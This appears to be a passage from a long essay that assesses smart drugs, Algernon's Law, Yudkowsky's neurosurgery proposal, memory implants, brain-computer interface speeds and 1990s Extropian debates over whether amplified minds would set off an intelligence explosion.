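Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used the knapsack problem, a task hard enough to leave room for improvement. People choose from items with different weights and values, and try to pack the most valuable set within a weight limit.

Suppose the limit is 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth $9, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $7 each. The first gives the most value per kilogram, but anyone who packs it has no room for the others and ends up with $9 instead of $14. With more items there are many more combinations, so people need to search systematically.

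Forty people aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo in varying order. They solved only about half the problems. They tried harder on the drugs. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones with a placebo. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack about six more times per attempt with methylphenidate, and seven more with d-amphetamine. Only the increase in effort with modafinil could be due to chance.

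Despite the extra effort, each move added less value with all three drugs, and the final knapsacks were worth slightly less on average. The chance of finding the best solution did not change significantly. People's first full knapsacks had less in common with the best one, and Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made their choices more random.

This is strong evidence against the idea that harder tests would reveal larger benefits. It is also the kind of drawback Sandberg warned about, since the drugs seem to have increased persistence while making the search less systematic. But the doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe, so smaller ones might do less harm.

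#### Who benefits?

Bowman and colleagues also report that people who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on a drug, and vice versa. This finding is less certain than the overall drop in quality. People who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on amphetamine, which is odd because the two drugs affect the brain in similar ways.

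Other research partly supports the idea that weaker performers gain more. According to Scientific American's *Turbocharging the Brain*, modafinil seems to give people with lower IQs a large boost, and more able people little or none. Methylphenidate is similarly more helpful to people with poor working memory. Such drugs could be very useful, but they would mostly bring people closer to the level of the most able, whereas the transhumanists wanted to exceed that level.

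Sandberg's imagined expert would need to know in advance which people will respond to which drugs. Bowman and colleagues also gave their 40 participants standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time, but could not use the scores to predict how a drug would affect anyone's performance on the knapsack problem. In the exam study, Sambeth and colleagues found that accounting for students' memory for strings of digits did not change the results. Other measures may be better predictors.

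### Was it just alertness?

Finney's suspicion got its most direct support in December 2025. In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) compared brain scans of children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning and more than 5,000 had not. The scans differed most in networks related to wakefulness and the anticipation of reward, and did not differ significantly in the networks that control attention. The pattern on stimulants looked a lot like the pattern in children who slept longer.

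Children with ADHD did better in school grades and test scores if they took a stimulant, and children who slept too little got better grades if they took one. Children without ADHD who slept enough did no better on a stimulant, except that they reacted about a tenth of a second faster.

Parents and doctors decided which children took stimulants, so the groups may have differed in other ways. To check the brain results, Kay and colleagues scanned five healthy adults with and without methylphenidate and found the same main changes, but five people are too few to settle much. *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* found that a different stimulant did change connections related to sustained attention, as well as those related to arousal. The two sets of connections overlap, so alertness and attention may not be as separate in the brain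 as Finney suggested.

Kay and colleagues think that stimulants make dull tasks feel more worthwhile, so people persist longer. This would explain the knapsack results quite well, and also why users are so enthusiastic. According to Scientific American, British and American researchers in the 1940s found that people on amphetamine rated their own performance highly but scored no better on most tasks than people on caffeine. These findings support Finney's distrust of people's impressions of their own intelligence and McGaugh's call for objective tests.

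Finney was therefore mostly right about attention, and Sandberg was right that some drugs improve memory in healthy people. But the best evidence for better memory comes from methylphenidate, a prescription stimulant with a risk of abuse, not from the choline and piracetam that made smart drugs famous. The promoters overestimated how much any of these drugs could do.

### The better drugs that did not come

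In 1991 companies were testing more than 150 new cognitive enhancers, and even McGaugh fully believed that they would eventually find a safe and effective memory drug. Scientific American describes what happened to four firms that looked promising in 2004. One went out of business, and another switched to working on breathing disorders. Hoffmann–La Roche bought the third for less than a dollar a share after several failed trials. The fourth, Helicon, received more than $100 million but never got a drug into late-stage trials.

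Given this, Finney's doubts about improving the brain by understanding it seem sound. He suggested two alternatives. Producing AI by an adaptive process has done far better, since today's AI systems are trained that way. Nobody has tried the other, cloning very intelligent people.

Researchers have produced more than 30 types of gene-altered mice that learn and remember better than normal ones, although most of the 200 mutations they tried made the animals worse. The improvements can also be narrow. A mouse in the neurobiologist Alcino Silva's laboratory learned simple things unusually fast but could not learn to complete a complicated puzzle.

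## Could brain surgery or implants raise intelligence when evolution had not?

Most people on the Extropians' list who wanted to change the brain had drugs in mind, but Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to use surgery. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) is a guide to raising intelligence by neurosurgery with the technology of the day, but it opens with a reason to expect most such attempts to disappoint.

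When Yudkowsky announced the guide on 18 November 1996, he worded the law as "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage". Taken literally, this covers drinking coffee, and it would be hard to show that coffee leads anyone to have fewer descendants. Later wordings are easier to defend. By the following May, list members were quoting a version about "simple major" enhancements, and a version from 2002 added "probably".

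### The inference and its weak points

The argument behind the law goes roughly like this:

1. Mutations constantly make small changes to how brains grow and work. If a drug or a wire can produce a simple change, some mutation could probably produce it too.
2. Over the long history of the species, that mutation would have turned up many times.
3. If it had helped its carriers leave more descendants, it would have spread until nearly everyone had it.
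4. People don't have it, so it probably didn't help.
5. Intelligence is useful for surviving and raising children, so the change must have had a cost that outweighed the gain.

Yudkowsky thought the human brain had recently grown a great deal, that evolution seemed to have already made all the major natural innovations, and that it could now raise average IQ only slowly. He allowed for exceptions to the law. He compared it to Murphy's Law, which engineers need to know even though things don't always go wrong, and wrote that it "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident".

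Others interpreted Algernon's Law more strictly. In May 1997 Sandberg told the list that a nootropic with only good effects was very unlikely, and another member, Carl Feynman, replied that the law made one impossible. Two people objected the same day.

Dan Hook (1997), who had been reading Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker*, doubted that evolution finds every simple improvement. The nautilus, a relative of the squid, has an eye like a pinhole camera. A small hole gives a sharp image but lets in little light. Almost any slightly curved, translucent material would solve the problem by acting as a lens, but the nautilus has never evolved one. Hook concluded that the way its embryo develops must rule out the change. In a second message, Hook cited the human eye, whose light receptors face backwards. Rewiring them would disrupt too much else in the embryo's growth. A similar barrier could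 stop the body from making a chemical that would help people think.

A reply to *Subject X17′s Surgery*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, extends this point by arguing that the law covers only changes evolution could easily make by itself, because far more brain designs would work than mutations can reach. This limit matters a great deal for implanted computer chips, which no mutation could produce, but less for a wire that only makes one region more active, since a mutation could do much the same thing.

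#### Did evolution have enough time?

Finney (2002) questioned the second step. He estimated that people had been evolving separately from the apes for about a million years, or perhaps 50,000 generations. Bacteria that reproduce every hour go through that many generations in about six years. He thought evolution could easily have missed some straightforward possibilities.

A rough calculation suggests that he had a point. Geneticists often put the effective size of the ancestral human population at about 10,000 people, who would have carried 20,000 copies of each gene. The chance that one particular letter of DNA changes into another particular letter is about 4 in a billion per copy per generation. The number of times a specific mutation would have appeared is therefore about

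20,000 × (4 × 10⁻⁹) × 50,000 = 4.

Most new mutations, even useful ones, die out by chance because the first few carriers may not pass them on. A mutation that gives its carriers 5% more descendants has about a 10% chance of surviving this stage. The expected number of times it survives is then 0.4, so the chance that it never became established is about twice the chance that it did.

But a hundred different mutations might have the same effect if the change only requires some gene to be a bit more active. The expected number of successes would then rise to 40, and evolution would almost certainly have found the change. So the law should hold best for crude changes that turn something in the brain up or down, which unfortunately is mostly what drugs and electrical stimulation do.

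#### Whose disadvantage?

In *Algernon and Nootropics*, Bowling (1997) accepted the inference but saw no reason to care. The law is about the fitness of genes, which he called "a non-issue, if not an annoyance" to an Extropian. Greater intelligence could make his genes less fit without harming him.

Bowling's logic was right, but it helps only when an enhancement makes people less likely to pass on their genes without harming the people themselves. A drug that made people lose interest in having children would fit that description, but one that caused seizures would do both kinds of harm. The law gives no way to predict which kind to expect.

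Yudkowsky replied on 14 May that an enhancement could reduce fitness in three ways. The clever person might become an outcast or decide that other things mattered more than reproduction. The change might run into a biological limit, such as the energy supply or the width of the mother's hips. Or it might improve one mental ability by taking resources from another. He thought trade-offs between abilities were the main reason for the law. He had published it because he was afraid that some would-be transhuman would stick a wire into his frontal cortex and expect to become a superman. He pointed out that in experiments with induced currents, stimulating that region had worsened performance by adding noise.

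He illustrated the trade-off with a search through possible moves. A search that considers *b* options at each step and looks *d* steps ahead examines about *b*ᵈ possibilities. With 4 options and 10 steps, that is about a million. If each possibility takes one neuron, doubling the neurons lets the search look only half a step further, because 4 to the power of one-half is 2. Suppose a second ability uses a million neurons to consider 16 options over 5 steps. Giving all of the second ability's neurons to the first would destroy the second and improve the first by 5%.

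This model explains why big gains are hard to get by moving resources around. It is also a problem for Yudkowsky's own surgical proposal, which relied on doing that.

### Ways round the law

Yudkowsky's guide described three kinds of exception. First, people might accept trade-offs that evolution would not, such as a general decline in other abilities in exchange for one very powerful one. Second, designers could combine changes that are each harmful alone but make up for each other's faults, a combination that evolution would need eons to assemble. Third, what is good for genes isn't always good for people. For example, people who can win arguments when they are wrong have an evolutionary advantage, so Yudkowsky suspected that the brain had a special mechanism for explaining away flaws in one's own arguments. He thought that a way to turn this mechanism off, or just a signal that it was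 active, might add as much to intelligence as all his other techniques together. Nobody has found such a mechanism in a single part of the brain where it could be switched off.

In the May message he listed some more specific possibilities:

- Extra neurons, perhaps from transplanted fetal tissue. Evolution had not enlarged the brain further because the head would not fit through the birth canal.
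- Faster neurons, even if they used eight times as much energy.
- A drug to make the brain as adaptable as a child's, or to delay puberty until the age of 22.
- Removing distractions such as boredom, so that a programmer could work 16-hour days for years. He warned against removing frustration, because it might prompt people to try a new approach.

Finney similarly argued that some drawbacks have become tolerable. A larger head once made a live birth less likely, but surgeons can now perform Caesarean sections, and a few more years of childhood would be no disaster.

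The law got a small test in October 1997, when Sandberg told the list about an experimental memory drug that had improved healthy volunteers' scores by 10 to 20% on most tests. Yudkowsky guessed that other abilities had probably fallen by 30 to 60%, and suggested testing memory for sequences of events and skills like catching a ball. Sandberg replied that the experimenters had found no significant loss in finger tapping or crossing out digits, though he admitted that these were simple tasks. He also expected a drawback, but a subtler one, such as forgetting old things faster while learning new ones faster. Yudkowsky's figures had no basis in the law, which predicts that there will be a drawback but not what it is or how large. That makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the drawback is in an ability nobody has tested.

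#### A question to ask of any enhancement

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Sandberg and Nick Bostrom later turned the law into a question they called the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a proposed change would be an enhancement, why have people not already evolved to be that way? They thought there were three kinds of good answer, which match Yudkowsky's exceptions fairly closely.

| Kind of answer | Why evolution didn't make the change | Yudkowsky's counterpart |
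|---|---|---|
| Changed trade-offs | It cost too much in the past but costs less now, or brings more benefit | Accept a cost that evolution would not |
| Evolutionary restrictions | Evolution lacked the tools or materials, or could not get there step by step | Assemble packages of changes |
| Value discordance | It doesn't help people leave descendants, but they want it anyway | Remove urges that serve only the genes |

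The brain's energy supply is an example of a changed trade-off. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. This was a serious burden when food was scarce. Today, many people would be delighted with a treatment that gave them more mental energy if its only drawback was that they burned more calories. Bostrom and Sandberg were more cautious about caffeine and modafinil. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does, so people who sleep less may be giving up something that still matters.

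In an updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe suggested that a greater capacity for handling abstract symbols might be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell, navigation or planning movements. This is a milder form of what Yudkowsky proposed in 1996. They thought minor neurological changes might be enough, because there has been little specific selection for mathematics or literacy.

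A good answer to the challenge removes one reason for thinking that an intervention can't work, but doesn't show that it does. The answer also needs evidence of its own, because it is fairly easy to invent a story about the ancestral environment that makes a favourite enhancement look promising.

The writer Gwern Branwen used this reasoning in *The Algernon Argument* (2010) to explain why most supplements fail to make people more intelligent. Several of the studies Branwen cites fit the law well. Members of one family had a mutation that seemed to raise their verbal intelligence but also gradually destroyed their retinas. Mice with extra copies of the NR2B gene learned better, but later work found that they also felt more persistent pain. Guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer offspring. These cases don't prove that every improvement has such a drawback, because they aren't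 a random sample.

Branwen also discusses iodine supplements, which the law does not rule out. They are simple and cheap, and can raise intelligence a good deal in children who would otherwise get too little iodine. Evolution could not put iodine into soil that had none. The supplements correct a shortage, so a child who already gets enough iodine gains nothing from more.

### Yudkowsky's surgical proposal

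Yudkowsky thought of the mind as a set of modules, groups of neurons that each handle one kind of processing, such as working out causes or combining small parts into a design. He wanted to give one module more neurons. The modules for reasoning are spread over the cortex, where a surgeon could not easily find them, but he thought emotions had clearer locations deeper in the brain.

Yudkowsky's plan was to use emotions to control mental abilities. He supposed that despair triggers the analysis of causes, because a person who keeps failing needs to know why, and that frustration triggers the ability to design something better. If a surgeon constantly and mildly stimulated the source of one such emotion, the matching ability would stay active and gradually take over neurons from other abilities. He expected this to work best in childhood. He called the resulting person a Specialist, someone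 with one ability beyond anything seen before and several blind spots.

In 1999 Yudkowsky summed up the idea as "robbing Peter to pay Paul". Almost every link in it lacked evidence:

- He called the connection between emotions and abilities his "Key Hypothesis", and described his pairings as tentative. He supported them with stories about why they would have been useful, and cited no experiments that tested them.
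- He identified the modules by watching how people solve problems, and admitted that two of them might really be the same one.
- Heavy use can change the brain, but he had no evidence that a stimulated emotion would do it. The nearest case is probably London's trainee taxi drivers, whom Branwen also discusses. Those who qualified after years of memorising streets had gained grey matter in part of the hippocampus, and they did worse than others at recalling a complicated drawing. That looks a little like specialisation, but it came from practising the skill itself.
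- He wrote that there was basically no way to predict the side effects in advance.

#### The evidence of one person

Yudkowsky relied heavily on his own case. He believed he had been born a Specialist, with a faulty frustration signal that made him unusually good at analysing causes but left him with very little mental energy. At 11 he had scored 1410 on the SAT, the American university entrance test, which he estimated was at least a one-in-five-million event. His energy had later fallen so low that he stopped going to school. He argued that two such unusual facts about one person probably had a single neurological cause.

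He acknowledged some of the problems. After writing the first version of the guide, he realised that he had skipped a grade, which made the published statistics about his score worthless. He also conceded that he had put most of the supporting details into words only after he had the theory, so he might have fitted them to it.

The inference of a single cause is also weak. By his own figures, more than a thousand people alive at the time would have had ability that rare. If one in twenty of them went through a long period of exhaustion for some ordinary reason, over fifty people would have had both characteristics by coincidence. Even if he was right about himself, a surgeon could learn very little from a difference present at birth about what an electrode would do to somebody else.

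#### Operating on healthy children

The guide called for tests on chimpanzees, followed by operations on children. Yudkowsky insisted on informed consent from the children themselves, not their parents. He noted that Specialists would be capable of adult reasoning much earlier than other people. But consent has to come before the operation, and they would gain this ability only afterward, if at all.

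Surgeons operate on children's brains to treat conditions such as severe epilepsy, and parents accept the risk because the child is already ill. A healthy child has nothing comparable to gain. If the theory behind this proposal was right, the method would also be certain to weaken some of the child's other abilities, because it works by taking neurons from them. A six-year-old can't judge whether becoming a great software designer is worth losing the ability to plan, and could not easily reverse the decision at thirty.

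Yudkowsky justified the loss by arguing that Specialists would widen the range of problems humanity could solve, and so help bring about the singularity. He also saw nothing wrong with a few blind spots if the Specialist was happy. When a list member asked whether people were evolved enough to use such methods without tremendous risk, he answered "Of course not" and called it a necessary risk. But the child would bear that risk, mostly for the benefit of others, and the expected benefit rested on an untested theory. That seems a decisive objection, and there is no sign that anyone tried the procedure.

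### What electrodes have done for memory

Researchers who want to stimulate the inside of a human brain usually work with epilepsy patients. Surgeons implant electrodes in these patients for a week or two to find where their seizures start, and many patients agree to do memory tests in the meantime.

Steady stimulation has a poor record. Nanthia Suthana and colleagues reported in 2012 that stimulating the entorhinal area, which carries signals to the hippocampus, helped seven patients learn their way around a virtual town. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues then stimulated the same area and the hippocampus itself in 49 patients, and reported in 2016 that this made memory worse. Yudkowsky had warned that applying current to a working brain mostly adds noise.

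Later researchers timed the stimulation more carefully. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues gave 25 patients lists of words to learn while a computer monitored their brain activity. The computer had been trained to recognise the patterns that came before a patient forgot a word, and it briefly stimulated the side of the temporal lobe only when it detected one. Researchers call this closed-loop stimulation, because the brain's activity determines when the current comes on. Patients recalled about 15% more words from the lists with stimulation than from those without. In 2023 the same group reported an improvement of about 19% in eight patients with brain injuries.

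In the group's earlier work, stimulation helped when the brain was in a poor state for learning and did harm when it was in a good one, which suggests why timing matters. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* reports a similar view from participants in an expert meeting, that timing and exact placement both appear critical.

#### A prosthesis for the hippocampus

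Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and their colleagues tried something more ambitious. When a person forms a memory, signals pass through the hippocampus from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. The team wanted to predict what CA1 should do from what CA3 was doing, and then make CA1 do it. In simplified form, their model adds up three quantities for each cell in CA1:

*w* = *u* + *a* + *ε*

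Here *u* is the effect of the incoming signals, *a* is the after-effect of the cell's own recent firing and *ε* is random noise. In the model, the cell fires whenever *w* reaches a threshold.

The team first tested the device on rats after blocking the connection between the two regions with chemicals. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, these rats got less than 50% right on a memory task without the device and over 90% with it.

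In 2018 Hampson and colleagues tested the method on eight epilepsy patients. They recorded each patient's brain during a memory task, worked out that patient's own pattern from the correct trials, and played it back into CA1 while the patient looked at new images. Short-term memory improved by 37% over the patients' own baseline. In a second test, in which patients tried to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes later, the improvement was 35%. According to the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, the patients' own patterns also did significantly better than random stimulation of equal strength and frequency, so the extra current alone doesn't explain the result.

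The follow-up was less impressive. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried to strengthen 14 patients' memory for particular kinds of image, such as animals or tools. Stimulation made a significant difference in only 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and about a third of those differences were for the worse. Among patients with impaired memory who had stimulation on both sides of the brain, 37.9% of the combinations changed significantly, and improvements outnumbered losses by more than four to one.

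#### Repair or improvement?

These results are evidence that an implant can improve human memory, which was not available in 1996. But the patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and those with the worst memories tended to gain most. The same team found this pattern again in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, where patients with past head injuries benefited more than those without. As with drugs, a device that helps people with poor memories may do nothing for someone whose hippocampus already works well.

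In rats without any damage, the prosthesis raised performance above the animals' own normal level. This gives some reason to think it might do the same in people, but the rats did only one laboratory task, so the experimenters could not check whether their memory got worse for other uses.

Memory is also only part of intelligence, and no comparable experiment has tested reasoning. Well over 100,000 people have had electrodes implanted for Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, usually for years. If constant stimulation deep in the brain could easily make people cleverer, doctors would probably have noticed. The best-documented mental side effect is that many patients become slightly worse at producing words quickly.

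Healthy people can try weak electrical currents through the scalp without surgery. When Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled the experiments in 2015, they found no reliable effect of a single session on any mental ability, though other researchers disputed their methods. The review *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes memory implants as "still largely exploratory", because scientists don't fully understand how human memory works.

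The closed-loop results fit Algernon's Law quite well. Constantly increasing brain activity, which a mutation could do, tends to make memory worse. The successes came from devices that monitor the brain and act at particular moments, or that copy a pattern from the patient's best trials, and a mutation could not easily do either.

### How fast can a brain talk to a computer?

When Vinge wrote about brain implants in 1993, he hoped for a direct connection to computers, not just better memory. He thought that a connection of even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need a vast number of precisely placed electrodes and a detailed understanding of how vision works.

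Implants have helped paralysed people but have not reached the lower figure. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, measures speed by having users click on squares in a grid. Someone who picks the right square out of 256 once a second transmits 8 bits per second. Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, reached 8 bits per second in 2024. The company's engineers got about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

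| Connection | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Vinge's figure for a useful link | 100 |
| Arbaugh's cursor control, 2024 | 8 |
| Healthy people with a mouse, same test | about 10 |
| Attempted speech at 62 words a minute, 2023 | about 6 |
| Vinge's figure for the optic nerve | 1,000,000 |
| Retinal implant with 378 points, 2025 | about 11,000 at most |

The speech figure comes from a Stanford team that used implanted electrodes to decode the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease. It is based on the assumption that written English carries about one bit per letter, and it is not adjusted for the system's errors, which affected nearly a quarter of the words. The retinal figure is based on the assumption that each point of the implant is either on or off, 30 times a second. That implant has helped many people with damaged retinas to read letters again, with a hundredth of the capacity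 Vinge thought possible.

In 2025 Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, reported reading more than 200 bits per second from the brains of sheep. Researchers played sounds to the sheep, and a computer identified the sounds from the electrode recordings. This shows that electrodes can pick up information at that rate, but not that a person could deliberately send it that fast.

Hardware is no longer the main obstacle to sending information out of the head. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, which together produce about 200 million bits of raw data per second, and its radio can transmit about a million. Users make choices through it at only about eight bits per second. The limit may be in the person. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology compared activities from typing to speed-solving puzzles in 2024, and estimated that people think and act at about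 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. If they are right, no implant will let a person make deliberate choices at 100 bits per second, and a healthy person with a keyboard has little to gain from one that reads their intentions.

Sending information into the brain has a similar problem. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses deliver around a billion bits per second, almost none of which people can consciously use, so it is not clear that an extra million would help. To make a healthy person more intelligent, an implant would have to take part in thinking, as the hippocampal prosthesis does in a small way. Nobody yet knows which signals would improve reasoning or where to send them.

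#### Neuralink and Merge Labs

Musk has said that he wants Neuralink eventually to let people keep up with AI, but its trials so far have had medical aims. The company implanted its device in Arbaugh in January 2024 and two years later reported 21 participants, mainly people with severe paralysis who use the implant to control computers and other devices. About 85% of the fine threads that carry Arbaugh's electrodes slipped out of place within weeks. Neuralink restored his cursor control by changing its software, and he still found the implant very useful. A healthy person would have much less reason to accept another operation if a software change were not enough.

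Sandberg's argument for wearable computers over implants still holds for people who can use their hands and eyes. Their hands and eyes already give them a fast connection to a computer, and they can replace the computer every few years without surgery.

Merge Labs is trying to build a brain interface that doesn't require surgery. It plans to reach neurons with ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company, which announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI as the largest investor. At that point it had a research programme but no working product. If the method works, it could make brain interfaces acceptable to many more people, but they would still choose what to do at about 10 bits per second.

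## Would amplified minds amplify themselves faster and faster?

Even a modest gain in intelligence could matter a great deal if people used it to find a bigger one. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine that could design better machines would set off what he called an "intelligence explosion", and Vinge thought amplified humans might set one off too. In May 1998 Dan Clemmensen and Anders Sandberg argued on the Extropians' list about how quickly such an explosion would happen to people working with computers.

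### The spike and the swell

Clemmensen and Sandberg agreed that collaboration between people and computers was the most likely path to superintelligence. Clemmensen expected the change to be almost instantaneous. He compared it to a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it, then freezes very quickly. On 8 May Sandberg replied that he was very sceptical of any single breakthrough that "leaves everybody but the initiator in the dust".

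Sandberg thought a device for designing better devices would soon run into some other limit. For example, a team might use design software to improve the software itself, until the user interface became the slowest part of the work. They would then need advances in interface design, which might depend on work in yet another field. He compared this to building a car. No one person can build one from scratch, because it takes mining, refining, metalworking, electronics and much else, but thousands of people have the knowledge between them. A superintelligence might likewise need communities of specialists trying out different solutions in parallel. He expected this to take at least a few years, partly because new hardware takes time to build, and because people make serious mistakes and sleep for a third of the day.

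The next day Clemmensen set out the difference between the "spike", his own scenario, and the "swell", Sandberg's.

| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or at most a few | Much of the research community, or perhaps all of society |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One, possibly including people who only seem to be independent | Probably many |

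Clemmensen thought the disagreement was mainly about how much a single technique could do. In the spike, a human-computer team finds a technique so powerful that it helps them quickly find another, in a different field if necessary. In the swell, each technique helps only modestly. People who invent a better interface can't use it to make a breakthrough in computer networking themselves, but they publish it and a laboratory of networking specialists puts it to use.

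Sandberg accepted this summary and added that the spike requires amplification of general intelligence, but he expected most techniques to amplify particular skills. A team that needed nanotechnology to get around a hardware problem would have to learn a new field. Bringing in trained nanotechnologists and giving them the amplification technique might be quicker. Even that could be slow, because an interface that had adapted to one person over the years might not suit anyone else.

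This part of Sandberg's case was stronger in 1998 than it is now. The tools he knew could not supply a specialist's knowledge, so a team had to find a specialist. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its later part relied on an area of number theory in which he says he has little mastery, and Claude supplied the knowledge he lacked. The other delays Sandberg listed, such as building hardware, remain.

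Sandberg explained in an essay the same year why he expected many superintelligences. He argued that inventions spread. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone a "yuppie's teddy bear" because almost only the rich had one, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population did. The United States could not keep nuclear weapons to itself. He also argued that a small group can't get far ahead in everything, because it lacks the necessary experts and would no longer be small if it hired them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

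### Does the past count as evidence?

Clemmensen conceded that the historical evidence supported the swell. Movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified human intelligence, and none had caused a spike. But he pointed out that a spike can happen only once, so its supporters did not consider history a guide. Sandberg agreed that their case depended on the new techniques being more powerful than any before.

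A spike can happen only once, which explains why nobody has seen one but gives no reason to expect one. History is still useful for the smaller question of how much one technique helps people find the next. Printing helped people invent the computer, but it took about five centuries. Computers have helped much more directly, since engineers use existing chips to design new ones.

In 1996 Clemmensen had used this as evidence for his side. He called a company that designs its next computer on its current ones a primitive version of a self-amplifying entity, and thought tighter integration could make the process run away. Hanson replied that the doubling of computer capacity every 18 months probably didn't depend much on how clever the researchers were. If more researchers or higher IQs made a big difference, he argued, companies would hire more people or pay a higher premium for brilliant ones.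 He thought good ideas were plentiful and most of the expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out. He also said people had already tried tightly integrated self-augmenting groups, "with poor success".

Hanson's argument from hiring offers little evidence about adding superhuman researchers, because a company can't hire anyone more intelligent than the most intelligent people alive. Hiring decisions are better evidence about adding more ordinary researchers, but even then a company may hire fewer than would be useful, because it gets only part of the benefit of faster progress.

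Hal Finney gave another reason for caution in drawing conclusions from history when the subject came up again on the list in September 1998. Perhaps computers had not yet sped up progress because they still did so little of the world's thinking. If they came to have thousands or millions of times humanity's total brainpower, and could use it as well as people do, our ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson answered that even then, computing power that doubled every two years might not produce the very fast growth Vinge described. Finney's answer is better than Clemmensen's because people can test it by seeing whether progress speeds up once computers do a large share of the research.

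### How quickly do improvements get harder?

Hanson had a more general objection to runaway amplification. He thought some people were imagining a single engineer who repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, with each improvement as hard as the last. He pointed out that under these assumptions the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

Suppose that the first 1% gain takes a time *T*, and that an engineer who is twice as able works twice as fast. Each gain then takes *T* divided by the engineer's current ability, and the total time for infinitely many gains is

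*T* + *T*/1.01 + *T*/1.01² + … = 101*T*.

If *T* is one month, the engineer's ability doubles after a little over four years, doubles again about two years later, and becomes infinite after eight years and five months. No real mind can become infinitely able, so the assumptions must fail at some point, but they might hold long enough for the growth in ability to change the world.

The result depends on the task staying equally hard. The table shows roughly how long each doubling of ability takes if each gain is harder than the last and the first still takes one month.

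| Increase in difficulty per gain | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 months | 25 months | 13 months |
| 1% | 70 months | 70 months | 70 months |
| 2% | 100 months | 198 months | 393 months |

If each gain makes the next one 1% harder, the added difficulty cancels out the engineer's extra ability and every gain takes a month. Ability then grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest, and never becomes infinite. If each gain makes the next one 2% harder, each takes about 1% longer than the one before. The engineer keeps improving, but each doubling of ability takes longer than the last. A change of one or two percentage points in how quickly the task gets harder can therefore turn an explosion into a slowdown, and nobody in 1998 knew how to measure that rate.

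Hanson expected the task to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. He gave several examples:

- Students learn more and also learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so additional schooling eventually brings smaller benefits.
- Factory workers become more productive with practice, but their improvement typically slows down over time.
- Average IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century as the world found better ways to think and teach, but the rise had been steady and had not accelerated.
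- Computers had been making engineers effectively "smarter" for decades without speeding up the improvement of computer chips, because the chips had become harder to design.

The chip example fits the middle row of the table, where growing ability and growing difficulty cancel out. Another list member, Damien Sullivan, argued similarly that engineers already used each chip to help design a faster one. He saw no reason why the next stage should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

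In a reply that Hanson quoted in late 1998, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson's examples all involved roughly constant intelligence and no positive feedback. He said rising IQ scores meant better brains, but those brains did not improve evolution, the process that had designed them. Better chips did not improve the engineers' brains either. If people could enhance intelligence, each gain would change which further improvements they could think of. In the terms of the table, a more intelligent engineer might notice easy improvements that had been missed before, so the task might not get harder.

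This is a fair criticism of the examples from schools and factories. It applies less well to chips, because design software does some of the engineers' thinking and runs on the chips they design. This positive feedback didn't cause an explosion. But most of the thinking still came from brains that stayed the same, so Hanson could not show what would happen if those brains improved too.

Yudkowsky had also published an illustration of runaway growth in which computers double in speed every two years. Once the researchers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because they think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on, so that computing power becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the number of people had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how quickly computers improved. Yudkowsky replied that he had only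 meant to introduce the idea of positive feedback and that the scenario was not plausible as it stood. He still expected the real singularity to be very fast.

### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

Max More doubted that superintelligence would arrive quickly or change everything at once. He accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence and faster hardware would then speed up their thinking. But a very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get help from slower minds. He also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to use theirs to become more intelligent. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

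Max More expected superintelligence to affect the rest of the world gradually, even if it appeared suddenly. He argued that it would need money and cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the companies around it. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise how they worked. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from closer integration of people and machines. This could spread quickly, but he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity".

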